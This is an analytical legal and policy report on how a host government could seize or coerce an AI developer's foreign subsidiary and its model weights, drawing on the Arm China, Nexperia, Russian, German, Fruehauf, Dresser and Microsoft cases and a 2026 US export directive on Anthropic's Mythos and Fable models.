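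The registry changed the name on 28 April 2022, almost 23 months after the vote. By then the board had voted again, unanimously, to appoint two new co-chief executives, one of whom, Liu Renchen, became the legal representative. An Arm spokesperson said in Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* that the Shenzhen authorities had given Liu a new business licence and a new seal. The old seal Wu held therefore no longer mattered much. Liu sat on Shenzhen's political advisory committee, and Che wrote in the South China Morning Post that the dispute had ended, apparently with the Chinese government's help. Caixin Global's *China Stories* (2022) likewise reported that SoftBank had to win over the Shenzhen government first.

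SoftBank may have given up some control of the venture in return for that help. Shortly before the change, DatacenterDynamics cited reports that SoftBank was willing to do so if Wu left. In March, Arm had already moved its shares in Arm China into a company that SoftBank controls, partly because the dispute made Arm China hard to audit and Arm wanted to list on a stock exchange.

Arm does not appear to have regained control of its subsidiary. Arm's *Form 20-F* (2025), a filing for American investors, states that neither Arm nor SoftBank controls Arm China's operations. SoftBank's side appoints a minority of the directors and cannot by itself pass measures that need a supermajority. Wu and his companies have kept suing since April 2022. By the time of the filing, they had lost every case that a trial court had decided, though some were under appeal.

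### What Arm still held

Throughout the dispute, Arm kept the designs it had not yet delivered. Arm China sold the licences, but Randall found that Arm sent its newest designs, called v9, directly from Britain to the Chinese chipmakers. Holding the seal did not give Wu the next generation of processors, which he could get only if Arm chose to license it to him. A developer that serves a country from machines at home keeps its model weights in the same way.

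Arm had less power over what was already in China. Arm China was modifying the previous generation of designs, v8. According to the 2025 filing, Arm China still holds or can access some important Arm technology and customer data on systems Arm does not run. Arm has a contractual right to audit the venture but says it cannot independently ensure that the technology and data are adequately protected. It also admits to past trouble getting accurate figures and prompt payment from the venture.

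Arm could have cut off new designs to the venture but kept supplying them. China brought in about 27% of Arm's revenue in 2020, and the venture was its only route to customers there.

Wu was a manager defying his own board without a government order, whereas S has received the ministry's letter. P would also start with all of S's shares, while Arm had less than half in Wu's case. But Arm won its board vote easily and still lost nearly two years because the registry did not act. If the host state wanted S's manager to stay, P's extra shares would not make the registry act any faster.

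### Safety clauses and reserved matters

The parent company can try to protect itself in advance with better legal documents. These work fairly well against a disobedient manager or a greedy joint-venture partner, but they are weak against the host state because a judge has to put the country's statutes ahead of any private agreement. No well-known ruling addresses a conflict between an AI safety clause and a government order, so these predictions rest on general legal rules.

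The most permanent place for a clause is S's articles of association, the company's constitution. The articles could limit S to running models that P has approved, with the safeguards P has chosen. Directors must normally follow the articles, and P could sue them if they didn't. A host court would almost certainly not enforce the clause against a valid order from its own government, because any company could then exempt itself from the law by shareholder vote.

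The clause could still be useful when an official only asks. Suppose someone from the ministry phones S's managing director and suggests loosening a filter. The director can truthfully say that the articles forbid it without a binding order. The ministry then has to issue one, which in Britain would need a judge's approval. (In a country where the official can simply threaten to arrest the director, the articles won't be much comfort.)

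Reserved matters are decisions that the subsidiary's board may not take without the parent's consent. The parent might reserve changes to the filters, copying of weights, and the appointment of the data centre's manager. In a joint venture, these rights stop the local partner from outvoting the parent on safety. The partner will probably want reserved matters of its own, and may use them to block the parent.

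A court would enforce the parent's veto against its partner in the subsidiary, and perhaps cancel a contract that the subsidiary signed without the parent's permission. But it would not let the subsidiary disobey a host-government ministry because the parent had withheld consent, and a gag order could stop the subsidiary from asking for that consent.

### Licences that P can revoke

The parent company could keep legal ownership of the model weights and license them to the subsidiary, on terms that end the licence if any government orders the subsidiary to break the central safety policy. The subsidiary would then have to stop using the weights and delete them.

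Arm has tried to enforce a clause like this in a friendly setting. It licensed its technology to Nuvia, a chip start-up that Qualcomm later bought. Arm ended the licence in March 2022 because Nuvia had not obtained its consent to transfer the licence to Qualcomm, and in August it sued both companies in Delaware to make them destroy what Nuvia had developed. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) recounts what followed. In December 2024 a jury found that Qualcomm had not broken Nuvia's licence and that Qualcomm's own licence covered some of the technology, but it could not agree on whether Nuvia had broken its licence. In September 2025 the judge ruled for Nuvia as well, and Arm has appealed.

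Four years after ending the licence, Arm had no court order requiring anything to be destroyed. The outcome depended on the wording of particular contracts, so P might win with better-drafted ones. But Arm was suing a private company in an independent court, and no government claimed to need the technology. P would have none of these advantages if the interior ministry had the weights.

A host court might agree that S's licence had ended and still refuse to make the ministry delete its copy of the weights. Even in the United States, if the federal government uses someone's patent or copyright without permission, the owner can sue for money but cannot get an injunction to stop the use. Once S has received an order to preserve or hand over the weights, deleting them to satisfy P could be a crime.

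Foreign arbitration, which Microsoft and G42 chose for their agreement, can help a parent company collect money from a partner with assets abroad. It gives the parent little control over model weights inside the host country, because the main treaty on arbitration lets that country's courts refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its public policy.

The licence gives P a legal right to stop sending new models, updates and technical help, and P can do this without going to a host court. The threat of being cut off also gives S's directors their own reason to contest the order, since S has little to sell without P's models. To carry out the threat, P would have to be willing to lose the market, and Arm was not.

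### Employment terms

S's contracts with its engineers could forbid them to copy weights or change safeguards without P's approval. If S fired an engineer for leaking the weights to a friend in the ministry, a host court would probably uphold the dismissal and might award S damages. But the court would very likely side with an engineer who had obeyed a compulsory order, because an employer cannot require staff to break the law. Firing someone for obeying might also bring S another penalty.

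The contracts also protect P only to the extent that P controls the company that signed them. At Arm China, Wu used his position as employer against the executives the board had sent to replace him. P can avoid some of this risk by directly employing, in its home country, the people with access to the weights, and leaving S with sales staff and technicians who have never had access.

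## When the state takes over the subsidiary

P's contracts and veto rights are of little use once P can no longer vote its shares in S. A state can take those votes through temporary management, in which it appoints its own manager over a company whose owners keep formal title. P would still appear on the share register, but someone else would choose S's directors and direct S's staff.

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, split in two in the autumn of 2025. The Dutch authorities took control of the company from its owner, and its Chinese factories then stopped obeying the Dutch headquarters.

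### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips such as transistors and diodes, and ships more than 110 billion a year. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, ran Nexperia as chief executive. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist, and on 29 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to all companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, including Nexperia.

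Dutch officials believed Zhang was moving the business to China. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) reported that he planned to ship machines out of sites in Germany and Britain and transfer patents to China. He had also founded a Chinese wafer maker, WingSkySemi. According to court documents described in Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*, he pushed Nexperia to order $200 million of wafers from WingSkySemi when it needed only $70 million to $80 million worth. Zhang denies the allegations.

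On 30 September the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law from 1952 that no minister had used before. His order barred Nexperia for up to a year from moving parts of the business, dismissing executives or taking other major decisions without permission, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The minister could also block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's supply of chips, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Wingtech could challenge the order in court, but the order stayed in force in the meantime.

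The minister had given himself a veto and left the managers in place. A week later, on 7 October, the Enterprise Chamber suspended Zhang and gave a temporary director the deciding vote on the board. The Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run, acted at the request of three of Nexperia's non-Chinese executives. It also transferred every share but one to an administrator. According to *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, published by the Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak), Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares and has lost only its majority of the votes. The judges left it one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

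The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the court case "completely separate" from the government's order. They were legally separate, because the order protected the supply of chips and the court was protecting the company. But Karremans told parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) that the state had joined the case and supported the executives' requests, because granting them would also reduce the danger he was worried about. A host government may therefore not need to remove a parent's manager itself if the subsidiary's other managers are willing to ask a court to do it.

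In about a week, Wingtech lost control of Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen, its wafer factories in Hamburg and Manchester, and the associated patents and money. According to Techzine's *Wingtech sues Nexperia for €1 billion*, Wingtech's auditor could no longer get information about Nexperia's business outside China and refused to approve the accounts, and Wingtech wrote off nearly 9 billion yuan.

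### The Chinese factories break away

Nexperia makes most of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, in Europe, and cuts and packages most of them in Asia. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). In this half of the case, the Dutch headquarters corresponds to P and the Chinese unit to S.

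On 4 October China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting certain products. Two weeks later the unit told its employees to follow only its own managers and reject directives from abroad, as Caixin's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025) reported. Nexperia's headquarters complained in *Update on company developments* (2025) that the unit had misappropriated the Chinese companies' seals, opened unauthorised bank accounts and directed customers to pay into them. Allen Wu had also relied on a company seal at Arm China. Nobody has published an order from Beijing telling the unit's managers to break away, and the managers may have been acting for Wingtech, which still owned the group.

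The unit now controlled the plants in Dongguan and Wuxi, their staff, the company seals and the local customers' payments, while headquarters still controlled the European wafers, the patents and the computer systems.

The Dutch headquarters first stopped supplying wafers to the Dongguan unit, on 26 October, saying that the local managers had broken the agreed payment terms. China Daily reported that the unit called this "completely fabricated" and said the Dutch side owed it about 1 billion yuan ($140 million). The headquarters kept selling wafers directly to customers, who then had to find another company to package them.

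Carmakers soon ran short of chips. At the end of October, Volkswagen had enough Nexperia chips for about another week of normal production, and it uses around 2,000 of them in each vehicle. In early November, after a trade deal with the United States, China began to exempt some exports from its ban. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November as a gesture of goodwill, 50 days after issuing it. The Enterprise Chamber's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not get its votes back. The Chinese unit remained outside the headquarters' control.

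### A year of looking for substitutes

In December the Chinese unit wrote to its distributors that it had secured wafers from Chinese suppliers for 2026. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that the promise covered only one product, a type of power chip used in electric cars and industrial equipment. Dongguan was running low on wafers for logic chips, transistors and diodes, which are Nexperia's most popular products. Techzine's live blog interpreted the promise more broadly, to mean that the unit could operate completely on its own for the year.

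On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia and kept its measures in place. The court found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues, restricted the powers of European managers and stopped honouring agreements with the economics ministry. The judges wanted "a situation of calm" in which the company could repair its supply chain.

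After about three weeks of calm, the headquarters disabled the office accounts of all its staff in China on the evening of 3 March, according to Gasgoo's *Nexperia China Operations Disrupted, Control Dispute Further Escalates* (2026). The staff lost access to Office 365 and to SAP, the software that handled production orders. By 6 March the Chinese unit was telling customers that it had restored most operations. The claim was self-interested but plausible, because the unit had had more than four months since the breakaway to prepare for being locked out.

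Replacing the wafers took longer. The unit turned to Chinese manufacturers that could make 12-inch wafers, which are larger than the ones Nexperia makes in Europe, and produced its first small batches in March. By August it claimed mass production, nearly 100% local supply and more than 40 billion chips delivered in eleven months, according to the Chinese state media report *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026). The unit's head sounded more cautious in September, telling Yicai Global that the new wafers had reached "risk production" in July and August, the stage when a chipmaker sells early output before it has fully proved a process. The unit expected its three main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year.

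By a rough estimate, the wafer cutoff reduced Dongguan's shipments by a little over 40%. If Dongguan had kept shipping 70% of Nexperia's 110 billion chips a year, it would have shipped about 70 billion in eleven months. The unit reports shipping 40 billion, and some of those chips probably came from wafers already in stock. Headquarters had seriously hurt the unit, but the unit survived and became harder to win back as it found other suppliers.

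### Rival courts

In May 2026, Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a Dongguan court, seeking 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia. The suit relied on China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). In August, Wingtech announced that the court had frozen assets worth 2.1 billion yuan and Nexperia's interests in Chinese subsidiaries.

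The headquarters has gone to Dutch courts, where it is suing Wingtech, the Chinese unit and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion and has won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). It still can't see the Chinese unit's books. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reported in October that the headquarters' requests had received no substantive reply.

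On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan, or face fines of up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials may now ask investors whether they want a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials had already proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and let outsiders take control of the rest. The officials deny trying to divide Nexperia but acknowledge that the Chinese subsidiaries have in effect separated and that Wingtech controls them. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

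For now, Wingtech controls the Nexperia factories in China and the Dutch appointees control those elsewhere. An AI developer in a similar dispute would likely keep its data centres in friendly countries but lose control of the one in the host state, even if it still legally owned it.

### Danone and Carlsberg in Russia

In April 2023 President Putin signed a decree that let the Russian state put the property of owners from "unfriendly" countries under temporary management. The federal property agency receives all of an owner's powers except the power to sell. The Kremlin presented the decree as a response to Western seizures of Russian property, and used it first on power companies belonging to Fortum of Finland and Uniper of Germany.

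On 16 July Putin also put two more businesses under state control: the Russian dairy business of the French company Danone, and Baltika, a brewer owned by Carlsberg of Denmark. Both parent companies were already trying to leave Russia, and Carlsberg had signed a contract with a buyer three weeks earlier. The decree stopped them from choosing who would get the businesses.

The Russian state took control of Danone's local subsidiary overnight, with about a dozen factories and more than 7,000 employees. The new director was Yakub Zakriev, the agriculture minister of Chechnya and a relative of its ruler, Ramzan Kadyrov. Danone kept its international brands and its research. The Russian company dropped the Danone name and sold Activia yoghurt as AktiBio, made in the same factories by largely the same people. In March 2024 Putin lifted the temporary management so that Danone could sell to a dairy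 company from Tatarstan, and the sale closed in May. The Financial Times reported a price of 17.7 billion roubles, then about $190 million, less than half the estimated market value.

Baltika had eight breweries and about 8,400 employees. The state put Taimuraz Bolloev, who had run the company in the 1990s, back in charge. Carlsberg still owned its international brands, so in October 2023 it cancelled Baltika's licences to brew and sell them. Carlsberg's chief executive said that Russia had "stolen our business". Baltika contested the cancellation in Russian courts. In November the police detained two former senior managers of Baltika on accusations related to its intellectual property, and Carlsberg said they were innocent.

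Baltika could keep brewing after Carlsberg cancelled the licences because it had its own popular Russian brands and its staff already knew how to make beer. Carlsberg sold the company in December 2024 to a firm set up by Baltika managers, for about 2.3 billion Danish kroner ($320 million). The deal also settled the lawsuits and transferred to Carlsberg the shares that Baltika held in Carlsberg's businesses in Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan.

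Both parents recovered some money, but only after the Kremlin approved a buyer, and neither got the business back.

### Germany's trusteeships

Germany had used a similar tool a year before Russia did. Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of Russia's state gas company, traded gas and owned Germany's largest gas storage site. Weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Gazprom tried to transfer the subsidiary to an obscure Russian firm, which ordered Gazprom Germania's liquidation. On 4 April Germany's economics ministry put the energy regulator in charge as trustee. The regulator could vote the shares, give the managers instructions and replace them.

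This gave Germany the offices, traders, storage sites and customer contracts, but Gazprom still had the gas. In May Russia sanctioned Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries, and Gazprom stopped supplying them. Gazprom Germania then had to buy replacement gas at crisis prices, and the German government lent it roughly €10 billion to keep it operating. In November Germany nationalised the company outright, and it now trades as SEFE.

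In September 2022 Germany also put the German subsidiaries of Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, under trusteeship. They had stakes in three refineries and accounted for about 12% of the country's refining capacity. One refinery, at Schwedt, had depended on a pipeline from Russia. When Germany stopped taking Russian oil from the pipeline at the end of the year, Schwedt ran below capacity on oil shipped through Baltic ports, and later received oil from Kazakhstan. Rosneft still owned the shares and challenged the trusteeship, but the Federal Administrative Court upheld it in March 2023, and the government has repeatedly renewed it.

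Germany and the Netherlands gave owners a real chance to argue in court, which foreign owners in Russia could hardly count on. Their reasons were also easy to defend. It would have been negligent, for example, to let a hostile state's company liquidate the country's biggest gas store during an energy crisis. But the owner lost control immediately in all of these countries, and a democratic host might also take control of an AI developer's data centre if its hospitals or army relied on it.

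### Does dependence on the parent deter seizure?

One hopeful theory is that a parent company can protect its subsidiary from seizure by keeping it dependent on the parent's engineers, updates and new models, because the state would gain little from a subsidiary that can't work without them.

Older research gives the theory some support. David Bradley's *Managing Against Expropriation* (1977), in the Harvard Business Review, examined American subsidiaries that foreign governments had taken over since 1960. Governments were less likely to take over subsidiaries that used advanced technology or traded heavily with their parent companies. Joint ventures with the host government had the highest expropriation rate, about ten times that of wholly American-owned subsidiaries. This is discouraging for a developer that plans a joint venture with a state-owned AI company, although the difference may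 be partly because governments insisted on joint ventures in the industries they most wanted to control.

In *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs* (1980), Stephen Kobrin counted 511 takeovers in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. They affected 1,535 firms, less than 5% of the foreign-owned firms in those countries. Most governments chose their targets carefully, favouring mines, oil companies, utilities and banks, which they could run or hire people to run, over manufacturers whose technology was still changing. In a 1984 follow-up, he found that takeovers had become much rarer after the mid-1970s. He thought governments had learned to get what they wanted through regulation and taxes, so they had less need to own the firms.

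Dependence is only one possible explanation for the correlation in these studies. A subsidiary that assembles its parent's parts may escape takeover because it is small and has nothing the government wants. Most of the governments in Kobrin's sample also wanted revenue or control of their natural resources. A government acting on security grounds may accept a large loss.

The recent cases fit the theory badly. The Dutch minister intervened at Nexperia even though its European factories make only semi-finished products that need further processing in Asia (DutchNews.nl, *Court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). Nexperia's Chinese unit broke away while it still needed European wafers. Germany took over a gas trader from an owner that was also the trader's main supplier, and paid billions for the consequences.

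Dependence did give the other side bargaining power afterwards. China's export ban helped persuade Karremans to suspend his order within 50 days. But that pressure came from a government that could stop car factories across Europe, and it still did not restore Wingtech's votes. P alone would have less leverage, and would lose some of it every month as the host found substitutes.

### What an investment treaty can recover

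A parent that loses a subsidiary may be able to sue the host state under an investment treaty. Under more than 2,000 such treaties, pairs of states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for expropriation. The investor takes its claim directly to a panel of arbitrators, without needing its own government's help or a host court's permission.

The parent must first have a treaty to rely on. Wingtech can use the one between China and the Netherlands. The United States has no such treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India or Britain, so an American developer could not sue directly over a seizure in any of them. It could instead own S through a company in a third country that has a treaty with the host. It would have to set this up before a dispute is foreseeable, because arbitrators reject claims from investors who reorganise after that point. The tobacco company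 Philip Morris lost a case against Australia in 2015 for this reason.

The parent must then show that the state's measures amounted to expropriation. LexBlog's *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands* (2026) applies a test from *Metalclad v. Mexico*, in which a town refused to let an American company open a waste site it had built. Under this test, a state can expropriate an investment without taking title if its measures effectively deprive the owner of its use. Temporary management of S could well qualify. An order to remove one filter almost certainly would not, because P would still own and run a working business. Treaties therefore offer little help against most orders an AI developer is likely to receive.

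Claims are also slow. Wingtech notified the Dutch government of its dispute on 15 October 2025, which started a six-month period for settlement talks before arbitration could begin. Wingtech puts the damage at more than $8 billion, though lawyers doubt it would recover the full amount, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. Arbitrators commonly take four or five years to reach a decision, and the losing side can then try to have it annulled. The former owners of Yukos, an oil company that Russia broke up, began their case in 2005 and won $50 billion in 2014. Russia fought the award in Dutch courts until October 2025, and the owners are still trying to collect.

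Even a quick win would not give P back its data centre. Arbitrators can order a state to return property, but they nearly always award money instead. The convention behind the World Bank's arbitration centre, which hears many of these cases, obliges other countries to enforce only the monetary part of an award. So P could perhaps seize a state-owned building in London to collect its damages, but no court there could make the interior ministry stop using the model.

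### Weights need no further deliveries

Nexperia's headquarters could hurt its Chinese factories because they used up wafers every day and needed more. Gazprom Germania's customers likewise burned the gas they bought. An AI model doesn't use up its weights, so if the state's manager at S has a usable copy, that copy will keep answering questions equally well without further help from P.

S's data centre would already contain the chips and software to run the model. Export controls might prevent the state from replacing chips that fail, but the chips could last for years. The state would also need people to keep the system running, and S's technicians or a local AI company could probably do this. The state could copy the weights in hours or days, whereas the Chinese unit needed most of a year to find substitute wafers.

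P would still have its newer models. A government that wants to offer its citizens the best chatbot may want them enough to negotiate, much as Chinese chipmakers still needed Arm's next designs. But an old model may be good enough for many of the uses that P's safety policy forbids, such as helping the interior ministry find out who wrote anonymous posts.

How much the state gains on the first day therefore depends on technical custody, that is, whether the files in the building can be used without P. If they can, P has very little time to act. The Dutch order barred Nexperia from moving assets as soon as it took effect. With a similar order to S, P could learn that S had a new manager only after everyone had been forbidden to delete the weights.

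## When two governments give opposite orders

The parent company must also obey its own government. Suppose the host country's interior ministry orders the subsidiary to hand over the model's weights, but the parent's home state has banned their export. If the subsidiary's staff obey the ministry, the parent may face prosecution at home. If they refuse, they break the law of the country they live in and can be arrested.

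Both orders can be lawful. International law lets a state make rules for its own territory and its own nationals. Two states can therefore plausibly claim authority over the same people at a foreign subsidiary, the host state because S operates on its soil and the home state because P owns S. No higher court routinely settles such conflicts. National judges mostly apply their own country's law, so the outcome depends heavily on which country holds the people and the goods.

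### Fruehauf's trailers

In the mid-1960s the French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers and other equipment from Fruehauf-France, which it planned to export to China. American shareholders tied to Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of Fruehauf-France, and the US embargo on China also covered foreign companies under American control. After American officials began to investigate, the Fruehauf group told Fruehauf-France to cancel the contract, according to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a summary of the case for law students. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract and threatened to sue.

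The American directors had a majority on the board and could normally have forced the cancellation. The French directors, led by the company's president, Raoul Massardy, went to a commercial court to stop them. The judges found that Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports and that cancelling could cost the company more than five million francs in damages. If the company collapsed, over 600 French employees would lose their jobs. In February 1965 the court appointed a temporary administrator to run Fruehauf-France for three months and carry out the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May, reasoning that judges should put the company's interests above the personal interests of its shareholders, even majority shareholders.

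The US Treasury then dropped the matter, accepting that Fruehauf no longer controlled the subsidiary and so could not be blamed for the delivery. The administrator's temporary control of the subsidiary had freed Fruehauf from its legal conflict.

P could hardly call the same outcome a rescue, because an administrator with three months in S's data centre could give the ministry a permanent copy of the weights. The French judges also didn't need to weigh French foreign policy against American policy. They acted to protect a business and its workers at the request of the subsidiary's own managers, much as the Dutch court did at Nexperia sixty years later.

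### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's government imposed martial law. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and banned American exports of equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, even if they had already signed contracts. Britain and France told their companies to ignore the ban (Cogswell, 1984, *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*), and the European Community formally protested that the United States had no jurisdiction.

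Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, was the first company caught between the two sides. It had agreed to supply 21 compressors, built with technology it had licensed from its parent in 1976. On 23 August the French government issued a requisition order obliging the company to finish and deliver them. Three days later French police supervised the loading of the first compressors onto a Soviet ship, according to Perlow (1983) in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*.

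Two hours after the ship sailed, the US Commerce Department barred Dresser France from any transaction involving American goods or technical data, though it soon narrowed the penalty to oil and gas. The Commerce Secretary estimated that such penalties would cost each of four European companies between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years. A court in Washington refused Dresser's request to suspend the penalty but never decided whether the United States could give orders to a French company. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November and announced an agreement with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc. Three hours later, the French foreign ministry denied being a party to it.

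Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texan group, had agreed to sell a French company geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground and help to find oil, for use in the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver them because of the American ban, and the buyer sued. On 17 September 1982 a judge in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver and set a fine for each day of delay. He considered Sensor a Dutch company because it was incorporated under Dutch law, regardless of who owned it.

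Under the Dutch ruling, the United States could have claimed jurisdiction if its national security or creditworthiness had been at stake (Appleton 1984, *Dresser Industries*). Reagan had based the pipeline ban on foreign policy. A government that bans the export of model weights would almost certainly cite national security, so its order might fare better in a Dutch court than the pipeline ban did. But a judge in the host state would still decide whether the danger was real.

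### Compulsion as a defence

Dresser argued in Washington that the French state had left it no choice. Lawyers call this defence foreign state compulsion. The principle is that one country should not punish a company for what another country's law forced it to do there. Dresser France's employees faced civil and criminal penalties in France if they defied the requisition.

The US government replied that Dresser France had not tried to get out of the French order and had even encouraged it. It cited testimony that the head of Dresser's compressor business, who worked for the American group, could have told the French company to obey either government and had chosen the French one. The dispute ended before a court ruled on the defence.

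A later case shows that a company can win in an American court by arguing that foreign law compelled its conduct, though winning may take years. In 2013 a jury found that Chinese makers of vitamin C had fixed their export prices, and the court entered a judgment of about $147 million. The makers said Chinese law had required them to coordinate prices, and China's commerce ministry backed them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that American judges need not accept a foreign government's account of its own law as conclusive. In 2021 an appeals court examined the Chinese rules, agreed with the makers and dismissed the case.

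The defence could spare P a fine at home, but only after P had lost control of the weights. P would also have to show that S contested the host's order and had not invited it. This could be hard to prove, because a manager at S who wants to please the ministry can quietly ask it for a formal order, and a gag provision could keep P from seeing the relevant letters.

### Microsoft's emails in Ireland

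A home state can also use the parent company to obtain what the subsidiary holds. In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. The emails were in a data centre in Dublin, but Microsoft's staff in the United States could retrieve them. Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not extend to Ireland. It lost in the trial court but won on appeal in 2016, when the appeals court held that the relevant 1986 statute did not apply abroad.

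The Supreme Court had heard the case but not decided it when Congress changed the law. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The Court then dropped the case because the government could get a new warrant.

Control is the broadest of these terms. It usually means a legal right to obtain the data, and some American courts also count the practical ability to get it. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares will have trouble arguing that it has neither.

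A company can ask the court to cancel a CLOUD Act demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have such agreements. For other countries, judges weigh the two countries' interests under older case law. Complying with a demand may break EU data protection law, which does not recognise a foreign court's order as sufficient grounds for transferring personal data unless an international agreement supports the order. Microsoft and its competitors have promised European customers that they will contest demands for their data.

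The CLOUD Act covers customers' data, not a developer's own weights, but American courts apply much the same test of control when they order companies to produce their own files. A host court could apply that test to S. If P keeps the weights at home but gives S's engineers a login that can download them, a judge could reasonably find that S controls the weights and order S to fetch them. Without that login, S can truthfully tell the court that it cannot comply.

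### Laws against obeying foreign laws

Some host states forbid local companies to follow certain foreign orders. The EU passed its blocking statute in 1996, mainly against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. A company incorporated in the EU, even an American-owned one, must not comply with the American laws the statute lists unless the European Commission grants an exemption. The company can sue to recover losses caused by those laws.

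In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Telekom Deutschland's cancellation of Bank Melli Iran's phone and internet contracts. It held that a company can breach the EU's blocking statute by complying with US sanctions even if no American official has ordered it to comply. But national judges must also consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate financial losses, and Telekom Deutschland's parent earned about half its revenue in the United States.

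The statute's list covers sanctions laws but not general American export controls, so the statute would not stop a European subsidiary from following a US order about AI models. The Commission could propose adding an export control law to the list.

Under rules from January 2021, China's commerce ministry can forbid companies to comply with any foreign law that it considers to interfere unjustifiably in China's dealings with other countries. Chinese companies can also sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against them, as Wingtech did when it sued Nexperia. If P had a data centre in China and shut it down on Washington's orders, its Chinese customers could sue S. A separate law forbids companies to give foreign courts or police any data stored in China without official permission.

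Blocking statutes penalize companies for obeying the home state but do not remove the home state's own penalties. Companies often decide that the American penalties are worse. The French oil company Total left Iran in 2018 despite the EU statute, because it depended on American banks.

### The US directive of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic's two most capable models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Fable was essentially the same model with safeguards added for the general public.

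On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. From then on, the company needed a licence to export or re-export either model, or to transfer it within a country, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The department counted letting a foreigner use a model over the internet as an export. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

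Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. It could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

American officials feared that people could get around Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the chief executive of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, had warned them of this. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in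 law.

On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic give Mythos to a set of trusted American organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with new safeguards, but Mythos stayed restricted to selected organisations. The EU had been offered Mythos in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

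The directive's legal basis was doubtful. The department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that neither had ever supported a licence requirement for every foreigner. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Legion, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, and the department lifted it soon afterwards. In July, the head of the department's export control bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

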